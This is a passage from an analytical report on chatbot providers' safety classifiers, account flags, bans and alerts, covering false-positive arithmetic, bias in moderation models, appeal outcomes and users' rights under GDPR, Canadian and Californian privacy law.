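The first few checks are inexpensive and reveal fairly little about users, but they are the easiest to evade. Each later check is harder to evade because the provider stores more personal information. Requiring an identity document at sign-up could catch far more returning users, but every user would have to give up anonymity so that the provider could recognise the few it has banned.

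Storing phone numbers as hashes, the digital fingerprints described earlier, gives them limited protection. A provider can compare the hashes without storing the numbers themselves, but there are few enough possible phone numbers that someone who stole the list and knew the method could try them all and recover the originals.

The provider also has to keep the identifier for as long as the ban is meant to last, which would explain why OpenAI doesn't promise to release a banned user's phone number. Enforcing the ban doesn't justify keeping the user's conversations too, unless the provider uses writing style to recognize banned users who return.

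Weak matches are also a problem, because a household or a whole school may share one internet connection. Using a match only to prompt a closer look at the new account may be tolerable, but banning the account on a match alone could lock students out for a classmate's conduct.

Even perfect linking wouldn't stop someone from moving to another company's chatbot. To prevent that, providers would need to share lists of the people they had banned, and a mistake by one company could then shut someone out of all of them.

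Banning an account also stops the provider from monitoring the person through it. If OpenAI had left Van Rootselaar's first account open and watched it closely, her later messages might have met even the old threshold, but OpenAI would have kept providing a chatbot to someone it considered dangerous. Banning her without a referral ended her use of that account but left everyone around her as exposed as before.

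### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Notifying someone who knows the user is a milder step than calling the police. After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert parents when a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a similar feature for adults called Trusted Contact, which lets a user choose someone to be notified when the user may need support.

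The adult version has the advantage of consent, because the user chooses the contact in advance. But it misses anyone who never sets it up, and the most isolated people may have nobody to name. It also does little to prevent violence towards others, because someone planning an attack has no reason to name a contact who might stop it.

Parents receive alerts only if their account is linked to their child's and the system detects the danger. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, alleges that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that no warning reached them. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) quotes his mother as saying that she was asleep in the same house. Parental controls had existed for six months by then. The allegation doesn't establish whether detection failed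 or OpenAI had no parent to notify. In either case the family gets no warning, which is an argument for asking teenagers to name an adult when they sign up.

### Has a flag ever prevented harm?

Among the lawsuits, a North Carolina case comes closest to showing that a flag or ban prevented harm. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife, Cheryl, plan to poison him in 2025. OpenAI says it banned her and gave the police information for their investigation, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'*. But Gates had already fallen ill, and he became suspicious because he found a handwritten note, not because of a flag. The note allegedly included the reminder "Clear all convos". Prosecutors later dropped the charges against Cheryl for lack of evidence.

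The case suggests that a provider's records can help investigators even when a user intends to erase them. But this benefit of keeping data comes after the harm, and a court order to preserve one suspect's account could often achieve the same thing.

The published totals, such as Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in six months, mostly measure how often providers act. Bot Mutiny reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had made more than 200 referrals, a tiny number for a service with over 900 million weekly users in February. OpenAI may be careful about whom it reports, or it may miss most dangerous cases. In its February update, OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement" with parental controls but didn't give the number of alerts.

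The hardest problem, even with more detailed counts, is working out what would have happened without the warning. Suppose a provider refers 200 people to the police, four of them would otherwise have attacked someone, and police visits stop two of those four. The provider sees 198 people who didn't attack anyone, and it can't tell the two whom the visits stopped from the 196 who were never going to attack. If the visits prevented more attacks, more of the correct warnings would look like false alarms.

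A very large controlled experiment could in principle show whether flags and bans prevent harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the risk of harm from 2% to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each of two groups. If the risk started at one in a thousand, they would need about 47,000 in each group to detect the same halving. They would also have to withhold warnings about half of the people they considered dangerous, which no company or ethics board should accept.

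Providers can more easily measure what follows a flag or ban than whether it prevented harm. They could ask the police how often an officer reached the person, found a weapon or arranged care, and publish the totals without naming anyone. For self-harm, they could ask the contacts who received an alert whether they already knew about the danger and whether they spoke to the user. OpenAI could also report how many banned people it catches opening new accounts and how long it takes to catch them.

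The most informative study may be one that re-examines old flags. OpenAI could apply its new referral criteria to a year of accounts that it banned under the old ones, count how many more people it would have reported, and ask the police whether any of them later hurt someone. Reviewers would need the original conversations, so a company that had kept only the scores couldn't run this study.

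## How often will a lasting flag fall on the wrong person?

When a danger is rare, most people a classifier flags will not be in danger, even if the classifier makes few mistakes. Keeping flags for a long time makes this worse, because false flags accumulate. Providers publish very little about how often their flags are wrong. The most useful evidence comes from OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis and from medical research on predicting suicide.

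### Few errors, mostly false alarms

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags. Its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag, so a specificity of 99% means a false positive rate of 1%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really are at risk, and it depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common the risk is.

As an illustration, imagine a service with 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,000 are at serious risk. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%:

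| | At serious risk | Not at serious risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged users are at risk, so the positive predictive value is about 8%. False flags outnumber correct ones by 11 to 1 because the 1% error rate applies to users who are not at risk, a group 999 times as large as the at-risk group. The flag is still informative, since a flagged user has about an 8% chance of being at risk, compared with 0.1% for users overall.

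The real rates may not be far from these. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A further estimate, which partly overlaps with the first, is that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With a sensitivity of 90%, these rates would give the following positive predictive values:

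| Signs | Users per million | With 1% false positives | With 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 1,500 | 12% | 57% |
| Psychosis or mania | 700 | 6% | 39% |

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It doesn't report what share of its own system's flags are correct. It also warns that its estimates may change significantly, and explicit signs in a conversation are not the same as serious risk.

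A false positive rate of 0.1% per user is harder to reach than it sounds if the classifier scores every message, because each message is another chance for a mistake. To keep the weekly chance of a false flag at 0.1% for someone who sends 100 messages a week, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless messages, assuming the errors were independent.

### How false flags accumulate

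Suppose the classifier achieves a weekly false positive rate of 0.1%, and each week's check is independent of the others. A harmless user's chance of going a year without a flag is then 0.999^52, or about 95%, so the classifier would wrongly flag about 5% of harmless users at least once in a year. At a weekly rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag about 41%.

How many people carry a false flag at any given moment depends on how long each flag lasts. If flags last D weeks, a harmless user carries one whenever the classifier has made a mistake about them in the past D weeks:

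share carrying a false flag = 1 − 0.999^D

This table applies the formula to the same million users, on the assumption that the same 1,000 people stay at risk throughout:

| Flag lasts | At-risk users carrying a flag | Other users carrying a flag | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 4 weeks | 1,000 | 3,990 | 20% |
| 1 year | 1,000 | 50,600 | 2% |
| 2 years | 1,000 | 98,700 | 1% |

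Once the classifier has found everyone at risk, the number of correct flags stops growing, but false flags keep accumulating. In practice, crises begin and end, so a year of flags would include more people who had been at risk at some point. But many of those flags would be out of date, and a flag on someone who has recovered is also wrong. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how long a safety summary lasts, so outsiders can't tell which row comes closest.

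A flag can also expire too soon. A one-week flag would miss someone who writes about suicide and returns two weeks later with a question about painkillers. The table supports basing a flag's duration on how long the danger usually lasts, and renewing the flag only when there is new evidence.

### Why the same people get flagged again

Real errors are not independent, because whatever confused the classifier this week will often still be there next week. The crime writer keeps asking about poison and the nurse keeps asking about overdoses. Suppose 1% of harmless users each have a 10% chance of a false flag every week, and the other 99% have none. The average is still 0.1%, but the year looks very different:

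| Per million harmless users, over a year | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| People flagged at least once | 50,700 | 10,000 |
| People flagged in three or more weeks | 21 | 9,000 |

When a classifier's errors cluster on the same people, fewer people get a false flag, but most of them get several. A provider that restricted accounts after three flags might expect to restrict 21 innocent people in a million and actually restrict about 9,000. In this case, repeated flags are weaker evidence than they appear, because they mostly come from the classifier misclassifying the same person again.

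In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's history of violations and sends warnings. Users who repeatedly misuse the service can then lose access. Human review before a ban should catch some mistaken flags, but not when the reviewer misreads a crime writer the same way the classifier did.

Breast cancer screening also applies an imperfect test repeatedly to mostly healthy people. According to *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, 8.2% of annual digital mammograms led to a false recall, and an estimated 56.3% of women would have at least one over ten years. If the errors were independent, the figure would be 57.5%, so independence is a good approximation for that whole population. But in *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, the estimated chance of a false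 positive over ten visits was 45.2% for women with a history of a breast lump and 17.2% for women without one. A population average can therefore badly understate the risk for people who share a particular feature.

Checking a flag with a second classifier may help less than it seems. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four language models 3,728 test cases for hate speech. All four got the same case wrong 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Many of these cases involved abuse of an individual, which the models tended to count as hate speech and the benchmark did not. Some of the shared errors are therefore disagreements about the definition.

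If one chatbot misjudges someone, its competitors may too. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes measuring this by dividing the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate that the systems' separate error rates would predict. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether relying on a single algorithm raises the risk of shutting people out everywhere. Nobody appears to have measured this for chatbot bans, which would require providers to compare their lists.

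### What suicide-risk research found

Medical researchers have tried for decades to predict which patients will harm themselves, and the same arithmetic limits their accuracy. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records, mostly from hospitals, insurers and national registries. The positive predictive value was 6% for suicide, 16% to 17% for self-harm treated in hospital, and 9% for studies that combined the two. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients over time, the models classed as low risk more than half of the patients who later harmed themselves or died by suicide.

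The imaginary classifier above was far better than these models. Dividing sensitivity by the false positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, which is how much a flag multiplies the odds that someone is at risk. The imaginary classifier's ratio was 90, while the pooled medical ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9. At the pooled sensitivity (45%) and specificity (95%) for suicide, the imaginary service would flag 450 people who were at risk and 49,950 who were not, so under 1% of its flags would be right.

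*The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, another systematic review, gives a much higher average positive predictive value of 41%, with individual studies ranging from 2% to 100%. Much of this variation can come from how researchers choose their samples. Two studies in the review by Spittal and colleagues had similar likelihood ratios, about 10 and 11. One covered 600 children from emergency departments, nearly half of whom had harmed themselves, and had a positive predictive value of 90%. The other covered about 3.6 million mental health patients, where the outcome to be predicted was suicide within 90 days, and had a positive predictive value of 0.3%. A chatbot's user base is much more like the second group.

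Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They recommended that hospitals assess the needs of every patient they treat for self-harm and offer all of them aftercare. A chatbot could do the equivalent without a lasting flag by answering every question about overdoses with some care, whatever the user's history.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that the preoccupation with positive predictive value is misplaced. They think a model should estimate a probability instead of sorting people into high and low risk, and that the right threshold depends on what clinicians will do with the result. This is a good reason not to dismiss a classifier on its positive predictive value alone. It also counts against storing a bare "high risk" flag, because the flag discards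 the probability and someone may later use it for a purpose its threshold was not set for.

Chatbot classifiers may well do better than the medical models, because they assess what a person is writing now, and recognising a stated plan is easier than forecasting an act months ahead. That advantage shrinks as the flag ages, because a provider that still relies on it three months later is using a record of what someone wrote then as a forecast.

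### Unequal errors

Small differences between groups grow when flags last. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of most users each week but 0.2% of people who write in a certain dialect, about 10% of the second group will get a false flag within a year, compared with 5% of the first.

Studies of related systems have found such differences. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which detectors of harmful content disproportionately flagged text resembling African American English, even when the text did not explicitly mention race. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) compared four commercial moderation services and found that OpenAI's was the least fair, especially with comments about different sexual orientations. They also found that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 could make the results fairer or less fair.

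Achara and Chhabra tested an older version of OpenAI's model. OpenAI announced a newer version in September 2024 and reported a 42% improvement on an internal measure of accuracy, with gains in 98% of the languages it tested. That is encouraging for people who don't write in English, but the company did not give a false positive rate for any language.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's input and output, on sentences from the web. Meta's Llama-Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively. The rates are high partly because every sentence had already triggered a simpler filter. In a sample of 500 sentences, weighted towards cases where the systems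 disagreed, two student annotators would have kept 91.3% of the content that the guardrails flagged.

Those sentences differed in more than the group they mentioned, so their other wording may explain part of the gap. When Wang and Song changed only the group in otherwise identical sentences, most of the differences in false positives disappeared. Those differences had come from reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a group use about themselves, which the benchmark included only for some groups. A person who uses reclaimed slurs will probably do so often, and could be falsely flagged repeatedly.

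In the same experiment, two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One model's explanations for its misses usually described the statement as personal dislike or as aimed at one individual. A violence classifier that made the same error could misclassify threats against a former partner as a private quarrel.

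Suicide-risk models have a related weakness, since researchers have often tested them on too few people from minority groups. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports lower sensitivity and positive predictive value for Black patients, sometimes zero. But one of its test groups included only one Black patient who had attempted suicide, and another included twelve, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* tested existing models on patients of an American Indian health service. The earlier validation of one of these models had not reported any American Indian patients. By Spittal and colleagues' figures for this study, a flag multiplied the odds of self-harm by only 1.3.

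None of these studies measured the self-harm or violence flags on ChatGPT or Claude accounts. Providers could start by rewriting test messages in several dialects and languages and comparing the scores, which would not require collecting anything new about their users.

### How much error each consequence can justify

Acting on a flag does more good than harm on average when

positive predictive value × benefit of a correct flag > (1 − positive predictive value) × harm of a false one

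If 8% of flags are correct, as in the first example, a correct flag has to do more than 11 times as much good as a false one does harm for flagging to help overall. A gentler reply could plausibly meet that requirement, because the nursing student only has to read a sentence about a crisis line before getting an answer, while someone in danger may get help. The balance is worse if the caution lasts for months or if ChatGPT withholds information that the student needs.

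Teen mode burdens an adult more, because it restricts several kinds of conversation and may continue until they verify their age. A ban takes away the account and sometimes years of work. If 8% of flagged people are at risk, a provider that banned on the flag alone would lock out about 11 harmless people for each one at risk. A police visit can frighten or endanger someone who didn't need it, so sending police requires much stronger evidence than a score.

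When health systems choose a threshold, they weigh the intensity and cost of an intervention against the positive predictive value, and they also consider their capacity and how well the intervention works, according to *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*. A chatbot provider could likewise use a low threshold for a gentler reply and a much higher one for restricting an account. A single stored flag makes this difficult because it doesn't show which threshold the user passed.

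Human review can greatly raise the positive predictive value. Suppose staff read all 10,890 flagged cases in the first example, correctly confirm 95% of the people at risk and wrongly confirm 5% of the others. They would confirm 855 correct flags and about 500 false ones, so 63% of the confirmed flags would be correct. They would also dismiss 45 people who were at risk and read the conversations of nearly 10,000 who were not.

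### Wrongful bans and failed appeals

Users appealed about 3.5% of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 10.6% of the appealed bans. If those reversals were the only mistakes, about 0.4% of all bans were wrong. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, 10.6% were wrong, or about 1.2 million. Neither assumption is safe, because operators of automated accounts rarely have a good reason to appeal, some wrongly banned people never try, and reviewers can reject a valid appeal.

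The success rate of appeals has also changed quickly. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, and the campaign site No AI Lockout, citing the company's figures, says about 3.3% of appeals in that period succeeded. The rise to 10.6% could be due to more mistaken bans, more generous reviewers or a different mix of cases.

OpenAI discloses less about this. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026 but no totals for bans or appeals. The section on accuracy and possible error in its 2024 EU report describes staff training and model improvements but gives no error rate for account terminations. In the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI wrote that human oversight helps limit mistaken outcomes, but again gave no error rate.

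*Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a wave of user complaints in November about sudden account bans. One user reported two rejected appeals, one after a few minutes and the other after about a minute. Another reported a ban over a supposed link to a previously closed account, the kind of matching that failed to catch the Tumbler Ridge shooter. OpenAI has promised that a person reviews appeals, which would be hard to reconcile with a one-minute rejection. However, the report does not establish how many bans were mistaken.

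In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, jungwuk first suspected that a classifier had misread instructions telling a moderation bot to delete sexual content involving children. Jungwuk later blamed a stranger's message, which a translation tool on a game server had passed through the account. OpenAI rejected the appeal. Nobody outside the company can check either explanation, but both are plausible. A rule against something contains the same words as a request for it, and an account can carry other people's text.

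Google has confirmed one mistaken ban. TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake* reports that an automated scan wrongly flagged a software developer's account as possibly created by a bot, and the developer lost access to his email, photos and a coding tool. Google restored the account after senior staff noticed his public complaint, and said the ban had nothing to do with AI use. The case shows that such errors happen, and suggests that public attention helps get them corrected.

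The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that social media platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a case, so the error rate across all decisions is probably lower.

Independent review has worked badly for suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports more than 14,000 requests to review social media suspensions, over 5,000 of them within the centre's remit. The centre could review the content in fewer than 150 cases, because platforms were usually unable or unwilling to supply it, and overturned the suspension in 35% of those. An outside reviewer of a chatbot ban would also lack the content if the provider kept only the classification score.

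## What rights do users have over these signals?

ChatGPT and Claude users can control very few of these signals through their settings. The main exception is ChatGPT's age category, which users can see and often challenge. European law gives people much stronger formal rights, including a right to ask for scores and notes that no settings page shows. But a provider can resist some requests, and a short-lived note may expire before the provider has to answer.

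The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their own controls. Where an entry is "not stated", a formal legal request might still succeed.

| | Retained score (Claude) | Account flag | Safety summary (ChatGPT) | Age category (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the user told? | Only through a general policy | Some warnings and bans; other flags not stated | Only through general announcements | By email and a prompt, if an adult account moves to teen mode |
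| Can they see it? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The category, but not the score |
| Can they correct it? | Not stated | By appealing a ban; otherwise not stated | Not stated | By verifying their age, if available |
| Can they delete it? | Not stated | Not stated; OpenAI may keep data after a ban | Not stated; it expires | Not stated |
| Can they refuse it? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; turning memory off doesn't stop it | By verifying, or by emailing an objection |

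Users can't learn from OpenAI's general warnings about safety context whether a note exists about them. ChatGPT can list sources, such as a past chat or a saved memory, under a personalised reply. OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped the reply, so a user can't rely on it to reveal a safety summary.

### Safety signals and data exports

A downloaded copy of the account's data may not include these signals. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says the export contains the user's "chat history and other relevant account data", but doesn't specify whether this includes classification scores, flags, safety summaries or the age category. Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* lists conversations, the account's user data and voice recordings, and doesn't mention safety scores.

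A user could look for safety signals in the exported files, and OpenAI's export includes a viewer with explanations of the files. Finding no signals would be weak evidence that none exist, because either company may hold data that it leaves out of its export.

An export also can't restore deleted chats. Users who expect to dispute a flag therefore have good reason to download their conversations before deleting them. Otherwise, the provider may have the only copy of the message that caused the flag.

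### Which legal basis covers a safety signal?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers data about any identifiable person, and Britain has its own version. Article 4 defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, reliability or behaviour. A self-harm score or predicted age stored with an account probably fits that definition.

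A company needs one of six legal bases, such as consent, to use personal data. For safety work, OpenAI's European privacy policy doesn't cite consent. It cites legal obligations where the company has them, and otherwise the "legitimate interests" of OpenAI or other people. Its examples include keeping information about accounts that break the rules, taking steps to prevent harm, and estimating age. OpenAI does ask Europeans for consent to personalise adverts, but it gives them no similar switch for safety summaries. One version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also puts trust and safety work under legitimate interests.

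Consent would work badly for most of these signals because people can withdraw it at any time, and someone planning violence would refuse. It works better for Trusted Contact, the alert feature described earlier, which adults choose to set up. OpenAI announced safety summaries, with no such choice, a week after *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

To rely on legitimate interests, a company must have a genuine aim and show that using the data is necessary to achieve it. It must also check that the person's interests and rights don't outweigh that aim, with particular care if the person is a child. Preventing a suicide or a shooting is a legitimate aim. Necessity is harder to show if, as suggested earlier, the chatbot could instead take care with every question about overdoses.

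The balance between the two sides also depends on how long the company keeps the data. Keeping a note for two weeks after an explicit threat seems easy to defend. Anthropic's seven-year retention of scores, which can outlast the text behind them, is harder to defend, and Anthropic gives no reason for the figure on its retention page. Under Article 5, a company may keep data that identifies people only as long as it needs the data, and it must be able to show that it complies.

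Another possible basis is vital interests, which is meant for protecting someone's life. OpenAI gives the example of safety alerts about teenagers. This basis suits an urgent call to a parent much better than it suits a number stored for years in case it becomes useful.

### Stricter rules for health data

A provider's note that a user wants to die is information about that user's mental health. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing health data unless a specific exception applies, even if they have an ordinary legal basis. The exception for vital interests applies only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and an adult typing to a chatbot can usually consent. The exceptions most likely to apply are explicit consent and a substantial public interest recognised in EU or national law.

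OpenAI doesn't name an exception for health data in its published list of legal bases. It might argue that a safety summary only records what the user wrote and is not a diagnosis. That argument is weak for a note about suicidal thoughts, since a fact about someone's health is still health data when they supplied it themselves. It is stronger for a score with no accompanying text, because a self-harm score of 0.94 could come from a novel, a nursing essay or a real crisis.

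National law may allow providers to use health data for safety without consent in some places. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, for example, permits some such use to safeguard children and people at risk. The same safety summary could therefore be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. A flag for threatening violence usually contains no health data, so providers have more freedom to use it.

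### How a user could challenge a mistaken note

The GDPR gives users in the EU several ways to respond to a mistaken safety summary, such as the one in the earlier example, where someone wrote that their brother wants to die and the summary attributed the suicidal thoughts to them.

**Information.** OpenAI has to tell users what it does with their data and why. Its European policy covers harm prevention in general terms, but the August 2026 version doesn't mention safety summaries, which the company announced in May. OpenAI lists only the factors, such as sensitivity and purpose, that it considers when deciding how long to keep data for safety reasons.

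The right of access lets users request their personal data through OpenAI's privacy portal or by email. It covers data that a company has generated about someone as well as data they supplied, so it should reach further than the standard export. A request that names safety summaries, classification scores, flags and the predicted age would be harder for OpenAI to answer with only a file of old chats. The company normally has a month to respond and can take two more for a complex request. If safety summaries last 30 days, a user's summary could expire before the answer arrives.

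**Correction.** OpenAI would have to correct a note that falsely attributes the brother's words to the user. Whether it would have to correct a mistaken score is less clear. The company could argue that the record is accurate because its classifier did output 0.94, even though anyone who relied on the score would draw a false conclusion. The user could reply that the score is incomplete without its context and ask the company to attach an explanation.

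While the company checks a disputed record, the user can ask it to store the record without using it. The company can still use the record in some cases, such as to protect another person's rights. For a note that lasts only a few weeks, this temporary freeze may help the user more than a correction would.

**Erasure.** Companies must delete data they no longer need or hold unlawfully. A user has a good case for deleting a note that was wrong from the start. Someone who wants OpenAI to delete an accurate record of a ban has a much weaker case, because the company can say it still needs the record to recognise them if they come back.

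**The right to object** depends on which legal basis the company relied on. If it was legitimate interests, OpenAI must stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh the user's interests. The right doesn't apply if OpenAI relied on a legal obligation or on vital interests. OpenAI lists all three bases for a broad category that includes harm prevention and age estimation, so a user can't tell in advance whether an objection to a particular signal would have legal force. Age prediction is the only one of the four signals in the table for which either company advertises a specific address for objections.

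### What two rulings on credit scores require

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or "similarly significant" effects on someone. A company may make such decisions only when a contract makes them necessary, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats this as a prohibition in principle, so the protection applies even if nobody invokes it.

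The CJEU gave that reading in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about a refused loan. OQ, a woman, had asked the German credit agency SCHUFA for the data behind a negative report and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but it kept the individual factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

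The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two reasons. A poor score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases, so the score effectively decided the application. A narrower reading would also have left people like OQ unprotected, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score and the bank lacked the information to do so.

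A chatbot provider usually produces the score and also acts on it, so it can't blame a separate decision-maker. The ruling matters more for human review. If a provider's reviewers confirm almost every flag the classifier raises, a court could apply the same reasoning and find that the classifier makes the decision. The ruling could also matter for Persona, whose age check OpenAI relies on to decide whether an adult leaves teen mode.

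In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit insufficient. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company that ran the check must describe the procedure it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which personal data it used and how.

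Disclosing the algorithm alone would not be a good enough explanation. Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* points out that the law doesn't require this disclosure either, and a company may be able to comply by explaining how different data would have changed the result. OpenAI currently gives no reasons, but it could tell a teacher placed in teen mode that frequent questions about homework had outweighed the stated birth date, and that a longer account history would have changed the estimate to adult.

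### Is a risk flag or teen mode "similarly significant"?

The GDPR's own examples of a significant effect are an automatic refusal of online credit and online recruitment with no human involvement. Courts don't appear to have applied the test to a chatbot's safety signals yet, so the last column below is a judgement:

| What happens to a wrongly flagged adult | Does a computer decide alone? | Would Article 22 apply? |
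|---|---|---|
| One guarded reply | Yes | Probably not |
| Repeated refusals to discuss medication | Yes | Possibly, if they affect the person's health |
| Teen mode that a quick check can lift | Yes | Probably not |
| Teen mode with no way to verify | Yes | Possibly, especially if the person needs ChatGPT for work |
| A ban | It depends on the review | Often, if no human seriously considers the case |
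| A referral to the police | OpenAI says experts help with difficult cases | Probably not, unless staff simply follow the score |

A stored flag that changes nothing is outside Article 22, however long the provider keeps it. Users still have the right to access it and have it corrected.

The best argument that teen mode has no significant effect on an adult is that the adult keeps the account and most of its features. But the restriction has no end date, and some adults can't use the verification process. A novelist who loses months of help with a book about suicide is more than inconvenienced. The effect on most adults in teen mode would probably fall below the threshold, but a court could reasonably find that the effect on this novelist was significant.

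The Austrian case suggests that the threshold may not be very high, because it arose from a contract for only €10 a month. But it's weak support for treating the loss of a chatbot subscription as significant, because an Austrian court had already decided that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law, and the EU Court was deciding what the company had to explain.

Teen mode also raises a problem when it correctly identifies a minor. The GDPR's preamble advises that solely automated decisions with significant effects should not concern a child, and age prediction exists to make decisions about children. OpenAI can argue that the decision protects them, but a law specifically authorising age estimation would give it a stronger defence.

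The dispute over bans would mostly be about human review. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in six months amount to about 63,000 a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would take around 130 people working eight hours every day, so computers probably made many of these decisions alone. A large share of the bans may have been against automated accounts, which have no rights under the GDPR. A real customer who was banned would have a strong claim to human review, a chance to give their side, and a way to contest the ban.

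### Canada's consent-based law

Canadian companies can't rely on legitimate interests. They generally need consent, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, and whether they can infer it depends on how sensitive the information is and what people would reasonably expect. Few people would expect a note about their suicidal thoughts to remain in use after they switched memory off. Implied consent is therefore a weak basis for safety summaries unless OpenAI makes them much more prominent.

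The federal law has exceptions for emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or security. These would help a provider that needs to warn the police immediately more than one that wants to keep a record for months.

Canadian regulators also expect the use of personal information to be necessary, effective and proportionate. Effectiveness could be the hardest to show, because providers have published little evidence that flags and notes prevent harm.

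In May 2026, four Canadian privacy regulators found that OpenAI had broken privacy laws. Their investigation began in 2023 and covered training data and the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The regulators made no finding about safety summaries, account flags or age prediction, so their decision doesn't settle whether any of these is lawful in Canada.

Some of the findings would still matter in a case about safety signals. According to a second commentary on Mondaq, the regulators found that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent for some uses of data, had not been open enough about its practices, and had no proper procedures for deciding when to dispose of personal information. The regulators also criticised its procedures for correction and deletion, but accepted that new tools had since made these adequate.

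BetaKit reported that the federal commissioner considered the complaint against OpenAI conditionally resolved, while Quebec's regulator still objected about consent. The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta left their findings unresolved.

OpenAI also promised to make its data exports easier to understand within six months, and to explain how users can challenge the completeness or accuracy of what they receive. That deadline passed in early November. The viewer now included with ChatGPT's export fits the first promise. But OpenAI's advice on incomplete exports covers only missing conversations and files, and doesn't explain how users can dispute something the company has inferred about them.

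### California's rights over inferences

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, personal information includes inferences that a company draws to build a profile of someone. In 2022 the state's attorney general confirmed that people can ask to see these inferences, even when the company generated them itself. A predicted age looks like such an inference. A statement in a safety summary that someone may be dangerous goes beyond recording what the user wrote, although OpenAI could argue that the summary does only that.

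OpenAI's US privacy policy doesn't list inferences among the personal data it collects, though it lists estimating people's ages among its uses of that data. OpenAI also says that it doesn't process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". This matters legally because Californians' right to limit the use of sensitive data doesn't cover data that a company handles without such a purpose. OpenAI published this version of the policy four days after it announced safety summaries. Its statement may be true if the summaries only repeat what users disclosed, but outsiders can't check that without seeing a summary.

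Californians can also ask a company to correct or delete personal data. The law lets companies refuse to delete data they reasonably need for security, which includes people's physical safety. A provider could therefore keep a well-founded note about a threat but would have more trouble justifying keeping one it knew to be wrong.

Regulations that California adopted in 2025 add rights over automated decisions, including notice, an explanation and, in many cases, an opt-out. Businesses that already use automated decision systems have until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Neither a ban from a general chatbot nor teen mode easily fits any of these categories. European law may be more useful to a wrongly flagged user because its "similarly significant" test is open-ended.

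### The case for secrecy

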